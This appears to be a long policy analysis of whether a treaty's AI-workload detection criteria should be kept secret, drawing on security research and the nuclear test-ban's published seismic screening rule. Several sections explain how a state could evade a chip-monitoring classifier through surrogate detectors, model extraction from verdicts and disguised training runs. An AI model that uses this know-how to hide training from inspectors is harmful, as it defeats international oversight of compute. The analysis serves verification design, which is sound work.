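Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, doubted that openness inherently favours attackers or defenders. His *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) starts from the observation that, after t hours of testing a large program, new failures appear at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. If closing the design makes every search λ times slower, t hours of testing achieve only what t/λ hours would in an open system, which leaves a failure rate of λK/t for anyone who searches at full speed. But attackers are also λ times slower, so they find flaws at a rate of K/t, as they would in an open system. Under these ideal conditions, opening or closing the design makes no difference to security, so Anderson advised looking for whatever gives one side an advantage.

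A secret national classifier would upset this balance between attackers and defenders. The inspecting state can test its own classifier knowing the rules, while the inspected state has to look for weaknesses without knowing them. If secrecy slows only the attackers, by a factor of λ, their rate of discovery falls to K/(λt), and secrecy helps. This advantage disappears when both governments design the classifier together, because both know the rules. It also shrinks if secrecy shuts out skilled outsiders whose testing the inspecting state cannot replace. Anderson's formula describes accidental flaws in software, and nobody has shown that weaknesses in a workload classifier follow the same curve.

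In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, an American law professor, asked when concealment works. One of his examples is a pit covered with leaves, which may stop the first intruder but not those who have heard about it. He argued that concealment's value depends on how well the hidden defence works against a first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. Concealment works poorly for mass-market software, since thousands of attackers can try it repeatedly and share their findings.

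Forbidden large-scale training looks more like the pit. A state would attempt very few such runs, each would be expensive, and a failure could expose the state before it had learned much. The inspectors could also refit the classifier between attempts. However, a government can pool everything its engineers know, and Cankaya points out that an attacker can test its methods in secret on a replica of the verification equipment. Hiding the criterion keeps that replica from being exact, so the benefit of secrecy depends on how closely the cheater can approximate the detector without knowing the criterion.

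Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, challenges Kerckhoffs's principle more directly, using a distinction from game theory. A poker player hides both their cards and their habits, such as how readily they bluff. Game theorists call these habits the player's type. A cipher's key corresponds to the cards and its algorithm to the type, so following Kerckhoffs's principle amounts to letting opponents know one's habits. Good poker players study their opponents' habits and conceal their own, and Pavlovic concludes that defenders can likewise improve their odds by watching how attackers behave and obscuring their own methods.

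He also gives a reason for optimism about detectors in particular. An attacker needs only one weak point to get into a fortress, but once inside has to hide every telltale mark, because the defender needs to spot only one. Someone disguising a training run is like the attacker who is already inside. Rahman and Tajdari's better results on groups of chips are consistent with this, since the traffic between chips is one more trace to hide.

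Pavlovic accepts that secret algorithms do not stay secret for long. Unlike encrypted data, a disguised program must still run while being unreadable, and theorists have proved that some programs cannot be disguised in this way. He gives the example of DVDs, which had to carry the key to their own encryption so that players could show the film. The protection lasted only until someone found the key. A classifier running on a device inside the inspected state's data centre would be similarly vulnerable, and the state might also recover the criterion by testing the device with its own workloads.

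Pavlovic therefore looks for another kind of obscurity, which survives even when the attacker can read the code. The attacker still has to invent an attack, and that can be hard even if the attack is easy to carry out once found. Pavlovic formally defines this difficulty as the computing time needed to derive the attack from the system, but he does not measure it for any real system. Rahman and Tajdari's white-box disguises had mixed success, but a state with more engineers and more time could try many more.

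## How a hidden criterion becomes known to the inspected state

The inspected state could learn a secret detection criterion through a spy or a leak, but it may need neither. Its engineers can fit their own classifier to similar chips, and they can learn about the real one from how it classifies their workloads. They can do both while the state complies with the treaty.

### Building a surrogate

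Building a surrogate for a chip-monitoring classifier takes little compute. The runs behind Rahman and Tajdari's classifier took 117 chip-hours, so a data centre with a thousand chips could repeat them in seven minutes. The code for those workloads, including the disguised ones, is public. The inspected state also knows exactly which models and software its own data centres use, which the inspecting state may not know.

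The two states probably do not need the same chips to build similar detectors. Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on eight of their nine types of chip, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this for each type. It was right every time on eight of them. On the other, Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip, it was right 99.4 per cent of the time according to the paper's text and 99.8 per cent according to its table. They present this as good news for a regulator, who could use one classifier at sites with unfamiliar chips. It also helps a cheater, whose own detector, built with data from different chips, would probably agree with the inspector's about ordinary work.

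How well a surrogate works depends on which chips its data comes from. Classifiers fitted to a single type of data-centre chip stayed above 90 per cent on other data-centre chips, but those fitted to a laptop or desktop chip often fell below 50 per cent on them. A hobbyist with a gaming computer would therefore build a poor surrogate, but a government would have data-centre chips to use.

The cheater also does not have to guess which learning method the inspectors chose. The random forest reached 98.2 per cent, another method based on decision trees came within 0.1 points of that, and a support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between the classes, reached 96.2 per cent. Only logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, did much worse, at 89.8 per cent.

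Two classifiers can agree on ordinary work and be equally accurate but still miss different disguises, and a cheater cares about the cases a detector gets wrong. For example, only one of Gargiulo and Kulp's two released classifiers caught Kimpson's hidden training run, so a cheater who had practised on the other would have had false confidence.

### Whether a disguise carries over

Researchers who study image classifiers call this the problem of transfer. An attacker alters a picture slightly until a surrogate classifier mislabels it, then submits the altered picture to the real target, which the attacker has never examined. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran the largest test of how much the choice of surrogate matters, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. Of 181 image classifiers, they used 18 as surrogates and attacked the other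 163 with nine published methods. Some of the classifiers were "defended", meaning that their makers had tried to make them resist such alterations, for example by training them on altered pictures. The pictures came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has a thousand. The attacks could change each pixel by at most about 3 per cent of its range in CIFAR-10 and about 1.6 per cent in ImageNet.

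The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the targets mislabelled. Fenaux and colleagues tried three defended surrogates on each collection, and the table uses the one with the smallest gain from matching.

| Target | No attack | Surrogate of the other kind | Surrogate of the same kind | Gain from matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5.98 | 28.21 | 77.41 | 49.20 |
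| ImageNet, undefended | 24.22 | 32.38 | 57.43 | 25.05 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.28 | 14.82 | 19.43 | 4.61 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.34 | 30.04 | 31.75 | 1.71 |

Matching the surrogate to the target helped the attacker a great deal when the target was undefended but, on average, only a little when it was defended. These averages understate the risk to defended targets, because an attacker would use the best method available. On CIFAR-10, the best method added about 17 points of error to defended targets when the surrogate was also defended, while no method added as much as 5 points when the surrogate was undefended. How well the surrogate resisted attack made no consistent difference.

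Fenaux and colleagues also calculated how much a defender gains by hiding whether its model is defended. An attacker who knows this picks the matching surrogate. A defender who hides it can occasionally use an undefended model, so the attacker sometimes picks the wrong surrogate. Hiding helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack method and image dataset, but by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine methods, hiding gained the defender nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

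They conclude that even so small a disclosure can damage security. That is true of their figures, but the size of the effect matters more for a treaty. Hiding a choice helps little when one option is nearly always better and the opponent can work that out. Any competent inspecting state would fit its classifier to disguised runs, so hiding this would gain it almost nothing.

These numbers may not apply to chips, where disguises could carry over better or worse. The surrogates and the targets had learned from the same public pictures, whereas two states would learn from different recordings, which should make disguises carry over less well. A cheater also can't adjust each reading separately, the way an attacker can adjust each pixel, because power, temperature and traffic all follow from the computation. But a cheater isn't bound by the 3 per cent limit and can reshape a run as far as its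 budget allows. Most of the nine methods were also made for neural networks and rely on gradients, which a random forest doesn't provide. Fenaux and colleagues tested only images and leave other kinds of data to future work.

The closest thing to a transfer test on chips is the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's contest, in which the cheater used the inspectors' previous classifier as its surrogate. The refitted classifier's detection rates there were 43 and 87 per cent, and it would probably catch an outsider's disguises more often. One of the disguises also used its copy of the classifier during the run. It trained while the copy put the probability of training below 0.30, and switched to other work when the probability rose. A cheater with a homemade surrogate could do the same, but the surrogate's scores might differ from the inspectors'.

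### Learning from verdicts

The inspected state can improve its surrogate by comparing it with the real detector's verdicts. In the general technique, which security researchers call model extraction, an outsider submits many inputs to a model, records the outputs and fits a copy to them. Labels alone can be enough, without scores or probabilities.

How quickly a state can learn a hidden criterion from verdicts depends on what it doesn't yet know. If its surrogate already reproduces the detector's scores and only the threshold is missing, each verdict on a well-chosen workload can halve the range in which the threshold might lie, so ten verdicts narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. Recovering hundreds of decision trees from yes-or-no answers would take far more verdicts.

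A secret key offers less protection here than it does in a cipher. In *KIDS*, Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to a program that watches network traffic for attacks. They made the method public and kept only the key secret, which was the set of characters at which the program cuts traffic into words. The program used the key both to model normal traffic and to score new traffic, so an attacker without it supposedly could not prepare traffic that would pass. Other researchers later showed, in two settings that differed in how much the attacker could observe, that anyone who could send requests and observe the reaction could recover the key with few queries.

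The same thing happened to Anagram, a detector that looked for unusual short sequences of characters and used a secret random mask to decide how to process each packet of data. *Randomized Anagram revisited* reports that an adversary who could send chosen inputs for a short period recovered the mask. Knowing the mask made evasion easier than it would have been without the randomness. Reusing a random draw of features carries a similar danger, because a cheater who worked out the draw would have only 20 features to disguise instead of 166.

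Adding random errors to the answers doesn't help much either, and under a treaty it would also lead to random accusations. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested a classifier that gave random answers more often when its confidence was lower. Across five small datasets, this cut the success of an attacker who trusted every answer by 22.9 per cent on average. An attacker who repeated each question five times and trusted only consistent answers recovered most of the loss.

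An inspected state can't test a detector as freely as these attackers did. If it used real training runs, each alarm would be evidence of a violation, but it can use permitted work instead. Rahman and Tajdari found that a language model reading its prompt at full numerical precision has almost the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training does. A state could lawfully run hundreds of variations on such work and learn from which ones set off the alarm and which didn't. Each alarm would be false, so the state could protest and ask the inspectors to explain, and a full explanation would disclose part of the criterion.

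Inspectors might notice the probing. Attacks that rely only on querying an image classifier often need thousands of queries, many nearly identical, and a defender can look for that pattern. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested such a detector against eight attacks, some of them designed to evade it, and found it more reliable than earlier detectors. The method would probably work less well in a data centre, where ordinary customers also submit thousands of nearly identical jobs. A state with a good surrogate could do most of its experiments in private anyway and use the real detector only for a few final checks.

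### Features held in reserve

Sethi and colleagues propose a defence that assumes the attacker will get past the classifier. The defender leaves some useful features out of the working classifier, so an attacker cannot learn that they matter by querying it. The attacker then imitates permitted behaviour only on the features the classifier uses, and the defender can detect the attack from the features left out.

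Sethi and colleagues tried this on the same five datasets, which include records of mouse movements by people and programs, features of fraudulent web pages, and handwritten digits. They reserved a random half of the features and attacked a classifier that used the rest. This classifier lost less than 5 percentage points of accuracy, but the attacker still evaded it about 99 per cent of the time, the same rate as when the classifier used every feature. Reserving features did make the successful attacks easier for the defender to see afterwards. The researchers fitted 50 simple classifiers, each to a random half of all the features, and counted how many of the successful attacks split their votes. That share rose by 28 percentage points on average, though on the mouse-movement data it rose only from 0.2 to 7.5 per cent. The same attacks got past a classifier fitted to the reserved features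 alone only 32 to 67 per cent of the time, so the defender could rely on that classifier while refitting the main one.

Their attacker knew only what it learned from queries, whereas a state can measure the importance of every feature on its own chips. If the inspectors reserved half of Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features, the state could compute all 166 from the same nine readings and disguise its training against all of them. Reserve features would surprise the state only if they came from a signal it didn't know the inspectors were recording, which is hard to arrange when the sensors are in its own buildings. They still limit what a state can learn from verdicts, and they force a careful cheater to build a more complete disguise.

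Sethi and colleagues also found a drawback in strict detectors that accept only what closely resembles known good examples. On the three datasets where they tried one, attacks succeeded 46 percentage points less often than against an ordinary classifier. But 23 to 67 per cent of the attack samples were hard to tell from genuine ones, compared with at most 10 per cent for the ordinary classifier, so there would be little to refit the detector on. Kimpson's detector, which raises an alarm at anything unlike the approved work, is of this strict type. A cheater who got past it might leave almost no trace in the same readings. Such close imitation should also take a lot of extra computing, since the chips still have to do the training.

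### How long a hidden criterion lasts

The inspectors control how many verdicts the inspected state sees. A detector that announced a result for every 30-second stretch would reveal 2,880 verdicts per chip per day, while one that announced a single monthly result per data centre would reveal 12 per data centre per year. Revealing fewer verdicts keeps the criterion hidden for longer but delays the alarm, so a forbidden run could continue for weeks after it was detected.

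Replacing the criterion makes old verdicts less useful to the inspected state. In Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, a defender who settles on one rule does worse than one who picks at random among several, because the attacker adapts to any fixed rule. If the inspecting state replaced its classifier every month, a three-month training run that a disguise slowed to half speed would have to pass about six versions. Monthly replacement helps only if the versions differ in ways that affect whether the disguise works, so the inspectors would need new labelled runs and false-alarm tests every month.

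If inspectors keep the raw readings, and not just the features or verdicts, they can later apply features that nobody had thought of when the run took place, and a cheater has to beat those too. In their last round, Rahman and Tajdari computed new features, which measure how quickly memory use levels off, from readings of the same nine signals. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or some 114 terabytes for 100,000 chips, which is a trivial amount for a data centre. If the operator stores the readings, the inspecting state also needs something like the hashes in Cankaya's design to show that they haven't changed.

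## The mb:Ms criterion, a published test for nuclear explosions

States have long experience with a detector whose criterion is public. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 but has not entered into force, forbids all nuclear explosions. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of sensors and an International Data Centre. Since 2001, the Centre has sorted seismic events by whether they could be explosions. Scientists publish the Centre's main formula and its threshold in papers and conference talks, so any state planning a secret test can be a white-box cheater from the start.

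The formula covers underground explosions because a cheater would most likely test underground. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, explain that a test in the air would release a lot of radioactive material and low-frequency sound, and a test under water would send clear sound signals through the ocean. An underground test hides these traces better, but it shakes the ground, as thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts do every year. Coyne and colleagues, most of them on the data centre's staff, called comparing two magnitudes, mb and Ms, the centre's most effective way of telling such events apart.

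### Why an earthquake has the larger surface waves

Earthquakes and explosions send out two main kinds of seismic waves. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior. The fastest of them, P waves, squeeze and stretch rock the way sound waves squeeze and stretch air. Surface waves travel along the Earth's outer layers, arrive later and oscillate much more slowly.

The body-wave magnitude, mb, measures P waves. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), seismologists take the largest swing A in the first four seconds of the signal and its period T, the time one swing takes, usually between half a second and a second. Each station's value is log10(A/T) plus corrections for distance, depth and the station itself, and the event's mb is the average over all stations. The surface-wave magnitude, Ms, comes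 from the largest surface waves with a period of about 20 seconds. Both scales are logarithmic, so one unit means a tenfold difference in amplitude, and both are imprecise. For example, stations' uncorrected mb values for the same event can differ by a full unit, and a scatter of about 0.3 remains after correction.

Explosions and earthquakes differ in how their mb compares with their Ms because they release energy differently. An explosion pushes rock outwards from a small cavity in a short jolt, which puts much of its energy into fast vibrations. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault over a far larger area and for longer, so more of the energy goes into slow vibrations. If the two produce equally strong P waves, and so have the same mb, the earthquake will usually have stronger 20-second waves and a higher Ms. An explosion also pushes about equally in every direction, which generates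 surface waves inefficiently.

The National Research Council compares an American nuclear test called Kearsarge with an earthquake at nearby Yucca Mountain. Their magnitudes were 5.6 and 5.7 on a scale based on fast vibrations, but the earthquake's surface waves were about ten times as large when they reached Pasadena, California.

The rule has one well-understood exception. Deep earthquakes produce weak surface waves, so they look like explosions. Anderson, Patton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Sources of Error and the Statistical Formulation of Ms* that if the data centre uses only the magnitudes, it will usually keep such an earthquake on its list of possible explosions.

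### The screening line

The centre's earlier rule, which Koch, in *Re-examination of Surface Wave Magnitude Estimates for the North Korean Event*, applied to a 2009 test, drew the line

Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.2.

If an event's Ms lay above the line by more than the error margin, the centre screened the event out as an earthquake or another non-nuclear source. The current rule has a slope of 1, so it depends only on the difference between the two magnitudes. Alvizuri, Kvaerna and Dando (2023), in *Seismic source characterization and screening for three mining events*, quote it from the centre's manual. It screens an event out if

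mb − Ms + 1.96σ < 0.64,

where σ is the uncertainty of the measured magnitudes. The margin of 1.96σ makes a poorly measured event harder to screen out.

For a hypothetical earthquake with mb 5.0, Ms 4.8 and σ 0.1, the left side is 0.2 + 0.196, or about 0.4. This is below 0.64, so the rule screens the earthquake out. *Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes*, by Walter, Dodge and colleagues, gives mb 5.7 and Ms 4.2 for the 1982 American nuclear test Atrisco. The difference is 1.5, so Atrisco would stay on the list whatever the uncertainty.

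The table gives the Ms that each event would need to reach either line, before the error margin.

| Event | mb | Measured Ms | Ms on the earlier line | Ms on the current line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented earthquake | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| Atrisco nuclear test, Nevada, 1982 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 4.93 | 5.06 |
| North Korean nuclear test, 2009 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.43 | 3.86 |
| Event in an iron mine, Kiruna, Sweden, 2020 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.68 | 4.06 |
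| Event at a mine in north-west Russia, 2022 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.80 | 3.36 |

The two lines cross at about mb 6.2. Below that, an event needs a larger Ms to be classed as an earthquake under the current line than under the earlier one, and the gap widens as events get smaller. The change therefore made the rule less likely to classify small explosions as earthquakes, and these are the explosions a cheater would have the best chance of hiding. The North Korean test lies above the earlier line, on the earthquake side, but below the current one.

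### Scores and categories

The data centre turns each criterion into a score, and a positive score counts as evidence that the event was not an explosion. One score comes from mb and Ms, one from the event's depth and one from sound recorded in the sea. *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, a 2025 conference poster by Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, gives the rule that combines the scores and how often each outcome occurs.

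| Category | Rule | Approximate share of events, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | mb below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | No score available | 19% |
| Not screened out | At least one score, none positive | 14% |
| Screened out | At least one positive score | 32% |

The centre recorded 469,339 events in those 13 years, or about 36,000 a year, so the 14 per cent that it measured but could not screen out come to roughly 5,000 a year. The share that it screened out rose from 45 to 95 per cent as magnitude increased. Between mb 3.5 and 4, 38 per cent of events lacked the data for any score, often because small events produce surface waves too weak to measure.

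The label "not screened out" implies little, as the 2020 event at the Kiruna mine shows. The centre gave it a score of −2.03, which left it on the list of possible explosions, although nobody suspects Sweden of a nuclear test. (Alvizuri and colleagues print its Ms as 3.9 in one place and 3.0 in another, but both values lie on the explosion side.) The Russian event, near where the Soviet Union set off nuclear explosions in 1972 and 1984, scored 0.23, and the centre screened it out. A 2021 event at a limestone mine in Tennessee had no measurable Ms, so the centre put it in the "insufficient data" category.

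The rule favours keeping events on the list because missing an explosion is the more serious error. The centre removes an event only if a measurement shows that it is unlike an explosion. Missing data and a magnitude below 3.5 are never grounds for removal. The final bulletin omits only the events that the centre has screened out, and keeps about 68 per cent of the total.

The combination rule is less cautious. One positive score is enough to clear an event, so each added criterion can only clear more events. The states' technical committee, Working Group B, considered a fourth score based on the ratio of P waves to S waves, which shake the rock sideways. It judged that the score would raise the chance of screening out an explosion, so the centre still computes the score but doesn't use it.

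### North Korea's tests

North Korea announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The early ones exposed a weakness in the earlier line because their surface waves were unusually strong for explosions of their size. The 2009 test had mb 4.5 and Ms 3.6, about 0.2 units on the earthquake side of the line, and it stayed on the list only because of the error margin. The first press releases about it also mentioned earthquake-like characteristics.

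Koch, at Germany's Federal Institute for Geosciences, downloaded the recordings and measured the surface waves again. At one of the 15 stations used for the published Ms, the signal did not rise above the background noise. Seven further stations in the treaty's network had recorded usable surface waves, and all but one gave an Ms above 3.6. Including them raised the average to 3.74. Koch concluded that the centre might well have screened the test out with these readings. The screening line was in the wrong place, so more data would have made the result worse.

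Selby, Marshall and Bowers re-examined the relation in *mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* (2012) and recommended the slope of 1. They published their event magnitudes in a supplement, with a source for each, so that others could check them. Under the current rule, the difference between mb and Ms for the 2009 test is 0.9, or 0.76 with Koch's higher Ms. Both values are above the threshold of 0.64.

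Anderson and colleagues found a second problem, in the way seismologists calculated the uncertainty. Averaging over many stations cancels the noise at each one, but it can't remove an error that all stations share, such as the effect of unusual rock around the explosion. They separated the two using 59 known explosions and 129 earthquakes and mining events from 1964 to 2000. Anderson and Selby (2012), in *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis*, worked the 2009 test through the corrected calculation for Working Group B. In an average explosion Ms is 1.4 units below mb. In the 2009 test, with magnitudes averaged from 27 stations, it was 0.933 below, which is 0.467 closer to an earthquake. Their measure of how unusual this is for an explosion is

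Z = 0.467 / √(0.15 + 0.1/27) ≈ 1.2,

where 0.15 is the variance of the shared error and 0.1 the variance of the noise at a single station. About 12 per cent of explosions would lie at least that far towards the earthquake side, so the test could easily have been an explosion. The usual calculation divides all the scatter by the number of stations, and with 27 stations it would have ruled out an explosion almost with certainty, even with the new slope.

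The same figures reproduce the current line. The standard deviation is 0.39, the square root of 0.15, and an explosion 1.96 standard deviations above the average has an Ms 0.64 below its mb. If the shared error follows a bell curve, about one explosion in 40 would still fall on the earthquake side of the line. Allowing for the measurement margin reduces that number.

Publication helped in this case because seismologists in Germany, Britain and the United States could apply the centre's rule to its own data and see how close the test had come to passing as an earthquake. The repair also depended on North Korea announcing its tests, which gave everyone correctly labelled examples. A secret test with the same magnitudes would have been ambiguous. The repair was still slow, and the paper with the new slope appeared six years after the first test.

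Nobody has fully explained the strong surface waves. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (Selby, 2015) considered the explosive power, the depth and the weakening of P waves as they travel through the Earth, and described the criterion's physical basis as still not fully understood. Walter and colleagues found that the ratio of P to S waves, at frequencies above about two cycles per second, separates all six tests from the region's earthquakes. Working Group B set aside this kind of score. Walter and colleagues also note that the ratio has failed on some very deeply buried Soviet tests.

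### What the published line gives a cheater

A cheater who reads the formula can calculate how much an explosion's Ms would have to rise, with mb unchanged, to fall on the earthquake side of the line. For an average explosion the rise is 0.76 units, which means surface waves almost six times as strong. For one like the 2009 test it is 0.26 units, which means surface waves 1.8 times as strong. With σ at 0.1, the error margin would raise that 1.8 to nearly three.

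Knowing the published threshold is much easier than producing seismic waves that pass for an earthquake's. To do that, an explosion would have to act like a larger and slower source. The criterion tests whether an event could be a single explosion at one point, so in principle it doesn't cover several charges set off at different places and times. But these would require more devices and more tunnelling, and each charge could leak radioactive gas, which the treaty's network also measures. Seismologists can't fully explain why North Korea's tests produced the waves they did, so they probably couldn't tell a cheater how to produce them deliberately. The cheater could copy the conditions, since published studies show where such explosions have taken place, but would have to test there.

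A cheater could instead set off the explosion in a large underground cavity, where the surrounding air absorbs part of the shock before it reaches the rock and so weakens all the seismic waves. This method, called decoupling, is meant to bring the event below the detection limit or the published cut-off at mb 3.5, rather than move it across the line. According to relations quoted by the National Research Council, a one-kiloton explosion in close contact with the rock has an mb of about 3.9 at the Nevada test site and 4.5 at the former Soviet site in East Kazakhstan. To bring the mb below 3.5, decoupling would have to weaken the P waves by a factor of about 2 in Nevada and 9 in Kazakhstan. But an event below the cut-off stays in the bulletin as "not considered", along with the rest of the 35 per cent of events that nobody has tried to classify, so it is not cleared as an earthquake.

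The remaining method is to set off the explosion during an earthquake. In 2012 the National Research Council concluded that earthquake signals cannot effectively mask those of an explosion. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025), in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*, tested this at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They scaled down recordings of explosions in Nevada to match smaller ones and added them to recordings that contained earthquakes. They ran a detector that compares new signals with the recording of a known explosion at the same place. It found a 1.7-ton explosion 97 per cent of the time in ordinary background noise and 37 per cent when an earthquake interfered.

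The loss is large, but it applies to a very small explosion. Treaty negotiators used one kiloton, almost 600 times as much, to illustrate what the network should detect. The earthquake also had to occur within 100 seconds and about 250 kilometres of the explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). A cheater would have to keep a device ready and wait for such an earthquake. The society adds that the earthquake would probably not hide a test completely, because monitors also look for other evidence, such as radioactive material in the air.

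Earthquakes can also distort the magnitudes. Condon, Keeble and Selby (2022), in *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin*, found that the centre's automatic processing sometimes assigns surface waves from a distant event to a closer one. If it assigned an earthquake's surface waves to a small explosion, the explosion's Ms would be too high, and the rule might screen it out.

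Masking and decoupling would work equally well against a secret formula, since they bury or weaken the signal before any formula is applied. Only imitation benefits much from publishing the formula. Even a successful imitation would remove the event only from the screened bulletin. Member states would still receive the full list and the recordings, and they judge events for themselves. Few of them seem to depend on the screened bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the full bulletin and 15 to the screened one.

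### How far the comparison with AI workloads goes

A workload classifier and the seismic criterion both detect a forbidden act by its side effects, some of which are hard to fake. An explosion can't easily be made into a large, slow source, and training can't avoid using energy to compute gradients. Publishing a criterion does less damage when it relies on effects like these than when it relies on the timing of a chip's readings, which a programmer can alter.

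The International Data Centre's four categories would also suit a workload treaty. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier divides AI work into training and inference, so work that looks only slightly like training counts as permitted. A published rule modelled on the seismic one would clear a stretch of work only if it resembled permitted use, and would leave the rest unresolved without treating it as a violation. This would be harder with AI workloads because there are far more cases. The International Data Centre handles 36,000 events a year, whereas 100,000 chips judged in 30-second stretches produce 288 million verdicts a day. If only 1 per cent stayed unresolved, inspectors would have to combine almost 3 million stretches a day before they could investigate any.

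Calibration data are easier to get for chips than for nuclear explosions. Anyone with a few chips can start a training run and label it. Seismologists can't order a nuclear test, and only North Korea has declared any this century, so their data are mostly decades old. Those data remain useful because rock and shock waves don't change, and the seismic line has needed one major revision since 2001. But new model designs, software and chips keep changing what training and inference look like from outside, and a classifier can fail on recordings unlike those it was built for, as Kimpson's rebuilt one did. If a treaty took six years to revise a published workload criterion, the criterion would no longer fit the machines in use.

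The two treaties also differ in who controls the evidence. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in other countries record a test whatever the testing state does. Power and memory readings come from sensors inside the inspected state's buildings. On the other hand, a nuclear test is over in seconds, while a large training run lasts weeks or months.

Whether states can practise evasion matters most in deciding whether to publish detection criteria. A state practising how to disguise a nuclear test as an earthquake would have to set off nuclear explosions, each of which would violate the treaty and leave a seismic record abroad. If a workload classifier were published, a state could privately test disguised workloads on a few unmonitored chips until one went undetected.

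## Shared data and national judgement under the test-ban treaty

The seismic formula can remove an event from a list of possible explosions, but it cannot determine whether a state has broken the test ban. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty left that judgement to governments. They agreed that every government would receive the same recordings, that the International Data Centre would apply one common screening rule to them, and that any state could apply its own rules. A treaty on AI training could likewise publish one detection criterion and let states use secret ones too.

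### Who holds the data, the rule and the verdict

Part I of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* separates shared data from national judgement. Under paragraph 20, the data centre gives every party "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all data from the monitoring network, raw or processed. Under paragraph 17, the standard screening criteria go into the centre's operational manual, and the parties' conference approves the first version. Under paragraph 18, the centre applies the criteria to each event and reports a number for how well the event meets them. The states make the final judgement on what the event was.

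A state that wants different screening criteria can give the centre its own. Under paragraph 21, the centre must apply them automatically, regularly and free of charge. Under paragraph 22, it also installs state-supplied software that can compute features not in the manual.

| Element | Who sets or makes it | Who has a right to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | The agreed stations | All parties |
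| Common screening criteria | The parties together | All parties |
| Common scores and bulletins | The data centre | All parties |
| National criteria and software | One state | That state, and the centre if it runs them |
| Results of national screening | The centre, for one state | That state |
| Final judgement | Each state | Whomever the state chooses to tell |

Nothing in Part I obliges a state to publish its national criteria. The negotiators included an explicit duty to share results where they wanted one. Under paragraph 20, for example, if the centre's experts help one state to analyse a particular event, the outcome is available to all parties. Paragraphs 21 and 22 contain no such duty and treat the output as the requesting state's own product. The centre's staff would still see any criteria they ran, so a state that distrusted them would have to process the recordings in its own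 facilities. Paragraph 22 also provides for this by committing the centre to help states build national data centres.

The common rule, by contrast, has no secret parts. Article IV of the treaty entitles any party to ask for the techniques that the centre uses to process and analyse data (*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, published in 2022 by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna). The same article allows states to use evidence from "national technical means", such as their own satellites and seismometers, and forbids other parties to interfere with these. A government can therefore hold private evidence as well as private criteria.

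This makes publishing the common rule less dangerous. A cheater who has studied the rule may know how to get an explosion screened out, but does not know what other governments look for in the same recordings. The cheater's seismologists can guess much of it, because every criterion relies on the same physics, but they cannot be sure they have guessed everything.

### How the parties change the common rule

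The treaty's rules for revision depend on the level of the document. Annex 2 of the Protocol lists features that the centre may use for screening, and *Annex 2 to the Protocol*, a short commentary, notes that the list is not exhaustive. The formulas and thresholds are in the manual. In workload-classifier terms, the states put the features in the treaty and the rest of the detection criterion in a technical document.

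To amend the treaty itself, the parties must hold a special conference where a majority votes in favour and nobody votes against. Technical changes to Part I of the Protocol or its annexes follow a simpler procedure. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, the Executive Council of 51 states has 90 days to make a recommendation, and the parties then have 90 days to object. If even one party objects to a change that the Council supports, the proposal goes to the full conference. If nobody objects, the change normally takes effect 180 days later, so the process can take about 14 months. The organisation's secretariat needs only the Council's approval to revise the manual.

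None of these procedures operates yet, because the treaty is not in force. The conference has never met, so it has not approved the screening criteria that the centre has used since 2001. For now the signatories settle such matters in a preparatory commission and its working groups. Working Group B kept the ratio of P to S waves out of the common rule, but Villagrán and colleagues report that the centre stores the unused score. A government that disagrees should therefore be able to set its own threshold for that score. Unlike a common rule, that threshold would not have to satisfy other governments, including the one that most fears clearing an explosion by mistake.

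The low demand for the screened bulletin suggests that governments prefer to judge for themselves. Even the version that adds the screening scores without removing any event has only 31 subscribers, about a quarter as many as the plain reviewed bulletin. Villagrán and colleagues say users may be less interested in the screened products, but they also note that the centre's training courses for national staff leave out event screening. Some users may not know what the scores are for. The counts also cover only automatic email deliveries.

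### The Kara Sea event of 1997

The arrangement was first challenged on 16 August 1997, less than a year after the treaty opened for signature, when seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. US officials suspected a Russian nuclear test, and the press reported their suspicion before the end of the month. Russia denied conducting a test.

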